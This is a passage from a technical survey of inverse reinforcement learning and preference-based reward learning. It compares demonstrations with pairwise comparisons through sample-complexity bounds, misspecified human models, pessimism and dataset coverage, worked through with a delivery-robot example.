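These are also worst-case theorems, so a sceptic who discounts the tabular bounds for that reason must discount these too. Their measure also ignores the size of the rewards. In the first example the operator is almost indifferent, and getting her preference backwards loses her only 0.02 in reward per trip. If every reward in the second example is a hundred times smaller, so that none exceeds 1, the courtyard is worth 0.005 to her and −0.005 by the learner's calculation. The relative error is as bad as before, but it makes little difference to her. It would matter more if a planner could find situations with far more of whatever distinguishes the two routes, because even a small weight with the wrong sign could then do damage. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of rewards or using a weaker measure of distance might soften the results, although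 the restricted set would have to contain the true reward.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. One of these, strong log-concavity, means roughly that the fit worsens at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from its best value. For the choice between A and B with β = 1, that rate is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. At p = 0.73 the rate is 0.197, so a bias of one percentage point moves the inferred difference by about 0.05. At p = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 percentage points moves it by about 0.1. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and Bhatia don't establish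 whether the condition usually holds, and that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Experiments are needed to find out how often large errors occur. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with several kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. They compared a learner that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed a soft-optimal person with β = 10. Assuming the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the learner knew the type, irrationality sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier.

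In one example, a short-sighted person is in a grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. A learner using the soft-optimal model treats her as having seen both, so it infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. It then performs poorly when it acts on the preferences it inferred.

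Another option is to learn the model of the person from data. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

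Hong and Bhatia tested their theory on control tasks with discrete or continuous actions, using both simulated and human data, and they report that the results agree with it. Human data are harder to use because an experimenter can only score an inferred reward if the true one is known. This usually means assigning people a goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find goals that people already have. Simulations avoid this problem, but the simulated biases follow formulas that the experimenter wrote. The experiments are good evidence that a wrong model of the human can cause more error in the inferred reward than irrationality does. They don't show how wrong the standard models are about people in general, though Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues (2021) that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

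### Limiting how badly the expert performs

Sample bounds can still be proved without assuming that the expert is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues assume only that the expert's loss lies in a given range, and they prove that CATY-IRL then needs the same order of samples from the environment as it does for an optimal expert. But more rewards are compatible with an imperfect expert's behavior, and the learner has to be given the range, which depends on the reward it is trying to infer.

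Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the limits they declare for their demonstrators do not exclude any of the true rewards. The method needs no formula for how people make mistakes. In a one-step choice, the operator might choose between the street, worth 0.7, and the courtyard, worth 0.3. These rewards follow Kim and colleagues' scaling, in which none is negative and they add up to 1. If she takes the street on 80% of trips, her true loss is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08.

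| Declared limit on her loss | Differences (street minus courtyard) that remain possible | Is the true difference, 0.4, among them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.025 to 0.1 | no |
| 0.08 | −0.1 to 0.4 | yes |
| 0.30 | −0.375 to 1 | yes |

If the limit is too strict, it rules out the true reward, and more trips cannot correct that. A loose limit keeps the true reward but also leaves many rewards under which the courtyard is better, and even the exact limit leaves some of them.

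Kim and colleagues bound how badly the truly optimal behaviour could score under any remaining reward. The bound is the difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the optimal behaviour, plus the declared limit. With the exact limit, the bound for the robot is |0.8 − 1| + |0.2 − 0| + 0.08 = 0.48, although the actual worst case is 0.1. With several demonstrators, the learner can use whichever mixture of them gives the smallest bound.

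A second guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, it requires a demonstrator who is close to their declared limit and would exceed it if that reward were true. The limits therefore have to be tight as well as valid, and the demonstrators have to be imperfect in usefully different ways. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

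They also construct cases in which two standard methods fail. One assumes soft-optimal demonstrators, each with their own β, and the other ranks demonstrators by quality. Both can learn a reward whose optimal behaviour falls short by a fixed amount, however small the first guarantee becomes. Kim and colleagues explain that likelihood methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't what they should do. They report that experiments in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models were consistent with their theory.

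Adding people doesn't help in the same way if they share a bias. If 10,000 people all feel the same pull towards the first item on a list, averaging their choices very accurately measures their preference and the pull combined. Limits on loss can handle a shared bias, but only if whoever sets them already knows how much loss the bias causes. The earlier result for an optimal expert joined by sub-optimal ones also needs such limits.

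### Learning from a person's noise

A learner that knows a person's β can infer the size of her preferences from her lapses, which it couldn't do if she behaved perfectly. Skalse and Abate's results extend this to whole policies. With the right model, a learner can identify the ranking of all policies from soft-optimal behaviour, but from optimal behaviour it can learn at most which policies are optimal.

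An experimenter could estimate β by giving the person a choice between options whose difference in value is known. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than the other, and she picks it 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.5, so her β is about 0.5, and her choosing A over B 73% of the time implies a difference in value of about 2 instead of 1. More data from the known choice would remove an error that repeating the choice between A and B could not.

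The calibration relies on the experimenter knowing what the test options are worth to her, which is easier for sums of money than for most things people care about. It also relies on her being equally consistent in both tasks. If she pays less attention to the test than to the choice between A and B, the calibration underestimates her β and overstates her preference, and repeating both tasks thousands of times won't correct these errors.

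## Demonstrations and preferences compared

The standard models of demonstrations and of comparisons are two cases of one model of choice. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use it to analyse both. A person faces a list of trajectories and picks one with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′)),

where R is a trajectory's total reward and the sum runs over the list. If the list has two entries, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. If it contains every trajectory that could start from the present state, it is maximum-entropy IRL, the usual form of the soft-optimal model when transitions are deterministic. The delivery robot has only two routes, so a demonstration by its operator and a comparison between the routes are the same observation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a comparison is a choice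 between two texts and a demonstration is a choice from about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

Rankings lie between these extremes. To train InstructGPT, a language model from 2022, OpenAI asked people to rank several answers to a prompt, and OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that learning from these pairs works, but that fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient when there is plenty of data.

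### The same rate in different units

For a reward that is linear in d known features, r = θ·φ, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood weights after n comparisons. Leaving out a regularisation term, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ),

where C is a constant and γ is the lowest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The matrix Σ averages ΔΔᵀ over the compared pairs, where Δ is the difference between the features of the two options. The left-hand side is therefore the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs that people actually compared.

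The 1/n rate for IRL is for a divergence, which behaves like a squared error. Squaring the bound above gives order d/n, which shrinks at the same rate in n.

For maximum-entropy IRL, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra factor of |T|² inside the root, where |T| is the largest number of trajectories available from any starting state. For the 1,000-token texts, this factor is about 10⁹³⁹⁸. Taken literally, the bound would make demonstrations useless, while relatively few comparisons would be enough. However, the later fast-rate theorem does not have this factor, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into comparisons could improve their bound.

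A fairer comparison uses Fisher information, the standard large-sample measure of how much an observation reveals about θ. For a demonstration, it is the covariance of the features over the trips the person might take. For a comparison, it is p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where p is the probability of picking the first option. Suppose an experimenter draws both options at random from the trips the person might demonstrate. The average of ΔΔᵀ is then twice the covariance, and p(1 − p) is at most ¼, so a comparison carries at most half the information of a demonstration, however many trips are possible. With 4,096 features, matching the accuracy of about 41,000 demonstrations would take at least 82,000 comparisons of this kind.

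The experimenter can choose which pairs to compare instead of drawing them at random, but the expert's habits determine what demonstrations cover. Suppose trips vary evenly in one feature, from 0 to 1, and the person is nearly indifferent to it. A demonstration gives information of 1/12 and a random comparison gives 1/24, but a comparison between the two extremes gives 1/4, as much as three demonstrations.

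### Ten thousand comparisons and the wrong route

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the comparisons are badly chosen. In terms of the robot, suppose the operator gives the courtyard a weight of −1 and shade a weight of 0.1, and that each route comes in a shaded and an open version. All but one of the n comparisons are between the shaded and the open courtyard. The remaining one is between the open courtyard and the open street. The trouble arises as follows:

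1. The n − 1 comparisons measure the weight of shade accurately. They reveal nothing about the courtyard, because both trips go through it.
2. In the remaining comparison, the operator picks the courtyard with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), about 27%, although she likes it less.
3. If she does, maximum likelihood gives the courtyard the highest weight it can. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, and under their limit this is about 1.36.
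4. A greedy policy, which takes the learned reward at face value, then sends the robot through the shaded courtyard.

| Trip | True reward | Learned reward after the unlucky answer | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded courtyard | −0.9 | 1.46 | −0.9 or less |
| Open courtyard | −1 | 1.36 | −1 or less |
| Open street | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaded street | 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

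The greedy policy loses 1.0 compared with the shaded street, and more comparisons of shade don't reduce that loss. The theorem states that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although one step of the proof assumes n > 500. The estimation bound still holds, because it averages over the compared pairs. With 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2.36 on a single pair contributes only 0.024 to the root-mean-square error.

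The last column of the table shows the remedy, called pessimism. The learner forms a confidence set of all the weights reasonably consistent with the answers. It scores each policy by its lowest reward relative to a reference option, here the open street, under any weights in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score. One answer can't rule out a weight of −1 for the courtyard, so both courtyard trips get low scores. After about 1,600 comparisons, the weight of shade is two standard errors above zero and the learner picks the shaded street. Before that it may pick the open street, which loses only 0.1.

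Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions of each size. The loss shrank under pessimism but not under the greedy policy. In general, they bound the loss of the pessimistic policy by the estimation error times a coverage factor,

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the average features of the best policy and v those of the reference. The factor is small if the compared pairs vary the features in which the best policy differs from the reference. When it is at most Λ, no method can improve on a loss of order Λ√(d/n) in the worst case.

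The choice of reference matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb, which in their own example is the open courtyard. Relative to that reference, the street trips are the uncertain ones, so with enough data the pessimistic learner picks the shaded courtyard and loses 1.0, even if the operator's one informative answer was correct. The theorem still holds, because the coverage factor is then about √n and cancels the benefit of more data. Pessimism makes a learner prefer options that the data covers well, so it helps only if one of those options is good.

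The failure comes from the choice of pairs, not from the use of comparisons. If the operator demonstrated trips with all four available, about 27% would go through the courtyard, and 100 demonstrations would estimate the courtyard's weight with a standard error of 0.23. With 100 comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard error would be 0.28.

### Asking a person only when the candidates disagree

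Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, let the learner choose what to compare while it explores the environment. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here means comparisons.) They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a person. The interface keeps a set of candidate rewards and works as follows:

1. The algorithm tries a trajectory and requests its reward.
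2. The interface checks whether the candidates nearly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory.
3. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
4. If they don't, it has a person compare the two trajectories many times and converts the share of wins into a reward difference. It then drops the candidates that fit the answers badly.

The algorithm needs no more samples of the environment than it would if it were given the reward. The number of human answers is a separate quantity, of order

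D² / (α²g²),

up to logarithmic factors. D is the eluder dimension of the class of rewards, which is roughly the number of features if the reward is linear. α is the lowest slope of the response curve, and g is the largest error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate.

Suppose a problem has 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and we want a policy whose total reward is within 1 of the best possible. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formula for the environment gives 3.2 million episodes. If people compare single steps and the reward can be any table of 400 numbers, the formula for human answers gives about 1.7 billion. If the reward has ten features, the same formula gives about 1.0 million. The number of human answers therefore depends on how complex the reward is, and doesn't grow just because the environment takes more samples to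 explore.

CATY-IRL's formula gave 69,000 demonstrations for ten features at a similar relative accuracy, or about 1.4 million actions at 20 steps each. That this is close to 1.0 million comparisons means little, because both formulas leave out constants and the methods guarantee different things. CATY-IRL estimates how well each candidate reward fits the expert's behavior, and badly wrong rewards can fit well. The interface produces a policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward, but only if the response curve is known.

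The repetitions in step 4 seem unrealistic. In the ten-feature example, the formula requires about 100,000 repetitions of each comparison, and the theorem assumes that the person's answers are independent. But a person who remembers her last answer will probably repeat it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings, since nobody would independently rank many copies of the same two items. They also give a more specialised algorithm that, in one setting, reduces the growth in the number of human answers from D³ to D, but its bound on that number also depends on how complex the environment is.

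### The cost of strong preferences

Once a person's preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes their answers. Under the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, they pick an option whose reward is lower by 10 about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one whose reward is lower by 12 about once in 163,000. A few hundred answers aren't enough to tell these cases apart. The bounds account for this difficulty through the lowest slope of the curve, which Zhu and colleagues call γ and Wang and colleagues call α.

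| Largest difference in reward | Lowest slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 490 million |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

If people compare whole trajectories, the largest reward difference can grow with the number of steps, so the bound on the number of human answers can grow exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the slope near the actual reward differences could replace the lowest slope in the bound, which could ease the exponential growth.

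A calculation shows why this is plausible. Measuring a reward difference of 10 to a standard error of 0.1 by direct comparison takes about 2.2 million answers, already far fewer than 1/α² suggests. With four intermediate options, each worth 2 more than the last, comparing neighbours and adding up the differences takes only about 24,000. The interface can't do this as it stands, because it compares every trajectory with the same reference.

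Demonstrations have the same problem, and it is harder to fix. The operator who took the street on 99.9% of trips revealed little about how much she disliked the courtyard. An experimenter using comparisons can pair the courtyard with something nearly as bad, but one using demonstrations has to find or build a situation in which the operator's best options are that bad.

### When the response curve is unknown or has no noise

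The theorems for comparisons assume that the learner knows the response curve. Wang and colleagues show that if it doesn't, even unlimited comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. For example, suppose a parcel can arrive early, on time or late. People prefer early to on time in 70% of comparisons, on time to late in 80%, and early to late in 90.3%. The robot can take a reliable route that is always on time, or a shortcut that arrives early 61% of the time and late otherwise.

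| Response curve | Early | On time | Late | Average reward of the shortcut | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | reliable |
| Two straight pieces, flatter beyond 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 | shortcut |

Both curves fit all three percentages. (The paper prints the shortcut's two probabilities in reverse order, which would make the reliable route better under both curves. Swapping them restores the result.) Choosing the wrong route in this example loses only about 1% of the distance between the best and worst outcomes.

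The loss is larger if people never make mistakes, because their answers then reveal only how they rank the outcomes. The rewards for arriving early, on time and late could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. If the shortcut arrives early half the time and late half the time, it is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second. Arriving on time is worth 0 under both, so a wrong choice between the shortcut and arriving on time loses 0.25, a sixth of the range of rewards.

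The ambiguity arises because people compare outcomes, but the robot has to choose between gambles. If the operator knows the odds and reliably picks the better route, one demonstration would show which route is better at those odds. A comparison of the two routes, instead of two parcels that have already arrived, would show the same thing.

Comparisons can also be useful without a reward. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Tversky (1969) in which people's preferences formed cycles, which no reward can produce under their model. For such cases, Wang and colleagues aim for the von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time on average. If people prefer route 1 to route 2, route 2 to route 3 and route 3 to route 1, each 70% of the time, this policy picks each route a third of the time. The counterpart of this approach for demonstrations is behaviour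 cloning, which also doesn't assume that a reward lies behind the data.

### What each source leaves open

With unlimited data, a known β and deterministic transitions, maximum-entropy demonstrations and comparisons of whole trajectories reveal the same information, namely the differences in total reward between trajectories that start in the same state. Neither reveals potential shaping that cancels out over the trajectory.

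Comparisons can reveal more if the experimenter asks about options that start in different states, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to this case. For example, a person can compare deliveries from two different depots, but a demonstration doesn't reveal which depot she would rather start from if she never had that choice.

She can also compare single actions, but her answer is then harder to interpret. In the main single-action case that Wang and colleagues study, people judge an action by its immediate reward. In the corresponding model of Zhu and colleagues, they judge it by the total reward they would get if all later actions were optimal. Suppose entering the courtyard gives 0.3 and leaving it takes 0.3 away. Someone who considers only the next step prefers the courtyard to a street worth zero, while someone who considers the whole trip is indifferent. A learner that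 assumes the wrong model of how she judges actions will misinterpret her answer.

The table lists the main results, along with Metelli and colleagues' lower bound and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for comparison.

| Result | What it counts | Assumed human | Need for the dynamics | Coverage condition | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, demonstrations | simulator queries | always optimal, policy known | learns them from the simulator | access to every state and action | the choice within the feasible reward set |
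| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | whole demonstrations | soft-optimal, β known | must be able to find the best policy for any reward | the expert's own trips vary every feature | nothing in the weights, if the coverage condition holds |
| Zhu and colleagues, demonstrations | whole demonstrations | soft choice among all trajectories, β known | known and deterministic | the possible trajectories vary the features that matter | weights on features that never vary between trajectories from one start |
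| Zhu and colleagues, comparisons | comparisons in a fixed dataset | Bradley-Terry, β known | none for one-step choices, known for longer ones | the pairs vary the features in which the best policy differs from the reference | weights on features that no pair varies |
| Wang and colleagues, comparisons | human answers, with environment episodes counted separately | known response curve with a minimum slope | learns them by exploring | none in advance, since the learner picks what to compare | a constant added to every trajectory's reward |

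Results for demonstrations and preferences can be compared directly only when they assume linear rewards and a known soft choice model. Under those assumptions, the error shrinks at the rate d/n for both, so neither has a general advantage in rate. The gap between millions of simulator queries and thousands of comparisons mostly reflects differences in what is being estimated and what is being counted.

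When every layer of a network is trained, the theory favours neither demonstrations nor preferences. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound for comparisons to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow, and they leave removing it as an open problem. The fast rate for IRL is proved only for linear rewards.

### Experiments that combine the two

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) tested whether demonstrations and comparisons work better together. Its method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward, then refines it with comparisons that the robot selects. The rewards are linear in a few features the researchers supplied, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle.

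The first experiments simulated people in three tasks. A planner that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations. The table shows how many comparisons the robot needed to reach the same accuracy with and without one demonstration.

| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

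One demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. This fits the theory, because each comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a near-optimal choice among many trajectories can provide many bits. On the robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of demonstrations in that task, which pulled the belief away from the true reward.

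They then asked 15 people to train a physical robot arm in two ways, using IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low, and the researchers tested it in arrangements that differed from the training one. Participants significantly preferred the DemPref robot's performance and said they would rather use that system again. With IRL, the robot often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and in one test it didn't reach for the goal.

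The study compares demonstrations alone with a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, so it doesn't test comparisons on their own. Bıyık and colleagues chose the amounts of data so that a simulated agent learned about equally well from both. Many participants found it hard to steer the arm with a keyboard, so their demonstrations were probably worse than the simulated ones. The result supports the view that the quality of human data matters more than its quantity. It doesn't show that comparisons are better when people can demonstrate a task easily. Participants also didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that each new question took about 45 seconds to appear.

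The choice of questions also mattered. One common method picks questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a comparison between two identical trajectories is optimal by this standard, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. They prefer questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. The robot learned faster from these questions in simulations, and participants in further studies found them easier to answer. They also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward, because the robot can then adapt its questions to the demonstrations.

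### How consistent people are in each task

The calculation that a demonstration is worth at least two random comparisons assumed the same β for both. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that people's demonstrations to robots are often suboptimal because the robots are hard to steer or because people have cognitive limits. If a person is nearly indifferent among many trips, the information in her choice grows with β². Halving her β for demonstrations therefore cuts their information to a quarter, so a demonstration that was worth two random comparisons is worth only half of one. The two are equally informative when her β for demonstrations is about 71% of her β for comparisons. A demonstration also usually takes her longer than a comparison.

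For DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons instead of estimating these values from the participants. Their formula for demonstrations also leaves out the sum over all other trajectories, so it isn't the full maximum-entropy model. The experiments therefore don't measure people's actual β in either task, which a fair comparison of the two sources would need.

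Demonstrations and preference comparisons may also measure different things. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Basu and colleagues (2017) suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, demonstrations would accurately reflect how someone likes to drive, and comparisons how she likes to be driven. More data of either kind would make the disagreement clearer, but the designer would still have to decide which reward the car should use.

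## Simulator access and coverage when the data come from people

The tabular lower bound of Metelli and colleagues assumes a generative model, which lets the learner observe the outcome of any action in any state. Most learners have weaker access. The table ranks four kinds of access from strongest to weakest.

| Access to the environment | What the learner can do | Where it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
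| Generative model | try any action in any state | board games, simulators that can load any state |
| Resets to recorded states | restart from a state in the demonstrations, then act freely | simulators with saved states |
| Episodes | start at the beginning and act to the end | physical robots, live websites |
| Fixed dataset | read recorded trips | driving logs, medical records |

The papers also make different assumptions about access to the expert. In the appendix by Metelli and colleagues, the learner can also ask for the expert's action in any state. Nobody can do this with a human expert, because there are too many states and she would have to imagine how she came to be in most of them. Zhao and colleagues make an assumption closer to practice. The learner, or whoever recorded the data, acts in the environment, and at each state reached, the expert either gives her own action or says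 whether she might take the action that was taken.

When the learner can run episodes, their bound on the number of episodes is of order

H⁴SA · ln N / ε²,

where ln N measures how many different rewards the estimate has to cover, and is at most about S. Here ε is an error in value, averaged over the states a policy visits. The measure therefore gives little weight to states that are almost impossible to reach. But the theorem holds only if ε is below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that means more than 10⁶⁴ episodes, so the result describes a rate of growth and not a usable sample size.

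### Why text is an unusual case

When one person writes a text alone, the transitions are already known, so the tabular lower bound requires no queries. The learner can also start from any text, so it already has a generative model.

This stops being true when somebody replies. Suppose an assistant learns to book train tickets from a human agent's conversations. The effect of each token within a message is known, but when the message ends, the traveller answers or the booking site returns a page, and the learner doesn't know how likely each reply is. A conversation with 10 exchanges of 200 tokens has 2,000 steps. Only 10 of these have unknown outcomes, but each of the 10 can have a vast number of them.

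The inferred reward depends on how travellers reply. If the agent always asks travellers to confirm the date, she may value the confirmation itself, or she may know that travellers often give the wrong date. Her messages fit both explanations. The learner needs data on travellers' replies to tell which is right, just as it needed to find out about the gate behind the courtyard. A language model could play the traveller, but the learner would then infer the agent's reward from the simulated travellers' mistakes, which may differ from real travellers' mistakes. In the example of the fork with two doors, a small error in a transition probability was enough to reverse the inferred preference.

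Long tasks for software agents are closer to robotics than to writing because earlier states are hard to restore. An agent that sends an email or pays for a ticket can't go back and try something else. A sandbox can restore files the agent deleted, but it can't undo an email's effect on the recipient. Restarting a physical robot takes time, and someone may have to carry it back.

### Restarting from the expert's states

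Many IRL methods alternate between picking a reward under which the expert outperforms the learner's policies so far and training a new policy on that reward. Each training step is a complete reinforcement learning problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that, in the worst case, these methods need on the order of Aᴴ interactions to reduce the learner's gap to the expert to half the best achievable value. With A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, that is about a trillion interactions.

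The demonstrations contain information that can shorten this search, because they show which states a good policy passes through. One of the two algorithms that Swamy and colleagues propose works backwards:

1. Place the learner in states the expert reached at the last step, and choose a policy for that step whose results no candidate reward can distinguish much from the expert's.
2. Move one step earlier. Place the learner in states the expert reached there, try random actions, and finish each episode with the policies already learned.
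3. Choose the policy for this step by the same test, and continue back to the start.

Each step needs on the order of H³A²/ε² interactions, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of policies and rewards considered. The final loss can be as large as εH², so keeping it below a twentieth of the range of total reward requires a smaller ε as the horizon grows. The total over all steps is then about 100·H⁶A² interactions before the logarithm. For 20 steps that is 100 billion, which, once the logarithm is included, is hardly better than the trillion needed without resets. For 40 steps it is 6.6 trillion, compared with 10²⁴ without resets.

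Finishing each episode also helps the learner allow for its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues describe a track with three rows in which the learner earns reward for staying in the top two, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose there are 20 steps, and the policy learned for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time. A learner that copies the expert's first action stays in the middle and loses 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 in reward on average, while one that plays out the episode learns to move up first and loses nothing.

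In the worst case, though, the factor of H² in the loss remains, because the learner practises only from the expert's states and an early mistake can take it to other states. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix resets with ordinary starts, and found this more efficient than standard IRL on simulated control tasks. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm learns a competitive policy in the worst case. It also gives a condition on the learner's policies under which such algorithms avoid compounding errors.

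Resets are less useful when the expert is a person and the learner is a machine that can't do what she does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver at a junction who understands hand gestures that a self-driving car can't recognise. A machine also learns little by practising from states that it can't reach on its own, or from which it can't continue as the expert would. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. It may also be able to hold a peg near a hole but lack the sense of touch to continue as she would.

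Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it is better to add restart states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest taking the states from the robot's own earlier attempts or from suboptimal demonstrations. In their simulated control and locomotion tasks, data that covered this policy better also gave better results. The extra data guide only the search for a policy, not the choice of reward, so the expert's demonstrations remain the only evidence of what she wants.

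### What a fixed dataset can identify

If the learner can't interact with the environment at all, some rewards stay undecided however long the recording is. A two-state problem shows this. A robot starts in state 1, where it can stay or move. On the second step it only collects the reward of the state it is in. Staying gives 0, as does being in state 1 on the second step. Moving gives x and being in state 2 gives z, where x and z are each between −1 and 1.

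The operator always stays, and nobody has recorded a move. Moving leads to state 2 with an unknown probability q, and otherwise leaves the robot in state 1. Her behaviour is optimal if

x + qz ≤ 0.

| Set of rewards | Condition | Share of all rewards (x, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible whatever q is | x ≤ 0 and x + z ≤ 0 | 37.5% |
| Feasible if q = 0.3 | x + 0.3z ≤ 0 | 50% |
| Feasible for at least one q | x ≤ 0 or x + z ≤ 0 | 62.5% |

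*Offline Inverse RL* proves that no method can do better in general. The rewards that are feasible under every environment consistent with the data form the largest learnable subset of the feasible set, and those that are feasible under at least one such environment form its smallest learnable superset. In the example, a quarter of all rewards are in the superset but not the subset, and even a million more recordings of the operator wouldn't show whether any of them is feasible.

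A learner that returns a reward from the larger set can give the unvisited action any reward. For example, x = 1 and z = −1 fit the recordings if q = 1. If q is really 0.3, a planner later given this value will move, because moving is then worth 0.7 under the learned reward. If the operator's own values are x = −0.5 and z = −1, moving is worth −0.8 to her.

The smaller set is safe but limited, because x in it is never above 0, the reward for staying. *Offline Inverse RL* shows more generally that, with only recordings of a deterministic expert, no certainly feasible reward gives another action a higher immediate reward than the expert's own. This excludes the rewards of people who turn down something they like because of what follows. For example, an operator with x = 0.2 and z = −1 would enjoy the move but avoids it because it leads to state 2 too often to be worthwhile. *Offline Inverse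 RL* notes that the restriction brings IRL closer to behaviour cloning.

A few recorded moves would help, and they needn't be the operator's. The unknown q is a fact about the environment, so a trainee's mistakes or a robot's random trials can reveal it. *Offline Inverse RL* counts the two kinds of data separately. The number of expert demonstrations it requires is of order

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)),

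where ρ is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and step on the expert's trips. With ρ = 1% and δ = 0.05, this is about 300. As in the tabular bound for an unknown policy, the accuracy ε doesn't appear. The other recordings have to supply the transition probabilities, and their number grows as 1/ε².

With limited data, the learner also has to allow for errors in its estimates. The second algorithm in *Offline Inverse RL*, PIRLO, shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one so that, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them. A designer can then check whether a proposed reward is feasible, infeasible, or undetermined by the data, while an algorithm that returns a single reward can't show that a reward is undetermined.

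### How much coverage a planner needs

Zhao and colleagues measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. It compares how often a policy of interest takes each action in each state with how often the recordings contain it:

C* = (1/HS) · Σ (frequency under the policy) / (frequency in the recordings),

where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. Their bound for a fixed dataset is of order H⁴S·C*·ln N/ε² episodes, so C* takes the place of the number of actions in the bound for a learner that can explore.

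Suppose the delivery robot's company has a log of trainees' trips, and the operator has marked which of their choices she would make. The table gives C* for two policies.

| Share of logged trips through the courtyard | C* for always taking the street | C* for always taking the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 12.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 125 |
| none | 0.25 | infinite |

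If 1% of trips go through the courtyard, judging the courtyard policy takes about 50 times as many trips as judging the street policy. If no trips go through it, there is no guarantee at any sample size.

The learner doesn't need to judge every policy, however. Zhao and colleagues lower each estimated reward by an amount that reflects how little data supports it, the same remedy that Zhu and colleagues use for comparisons. The result r̂ then never exceeds the reward r that it estimates. If the planner picks the best policy π̂ under r̂, then

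V^π̂(r) ≥ V^π̂(r̂) ≥ V^{π_E}(r̂) ≥ V^{π_E}(r) − ε.

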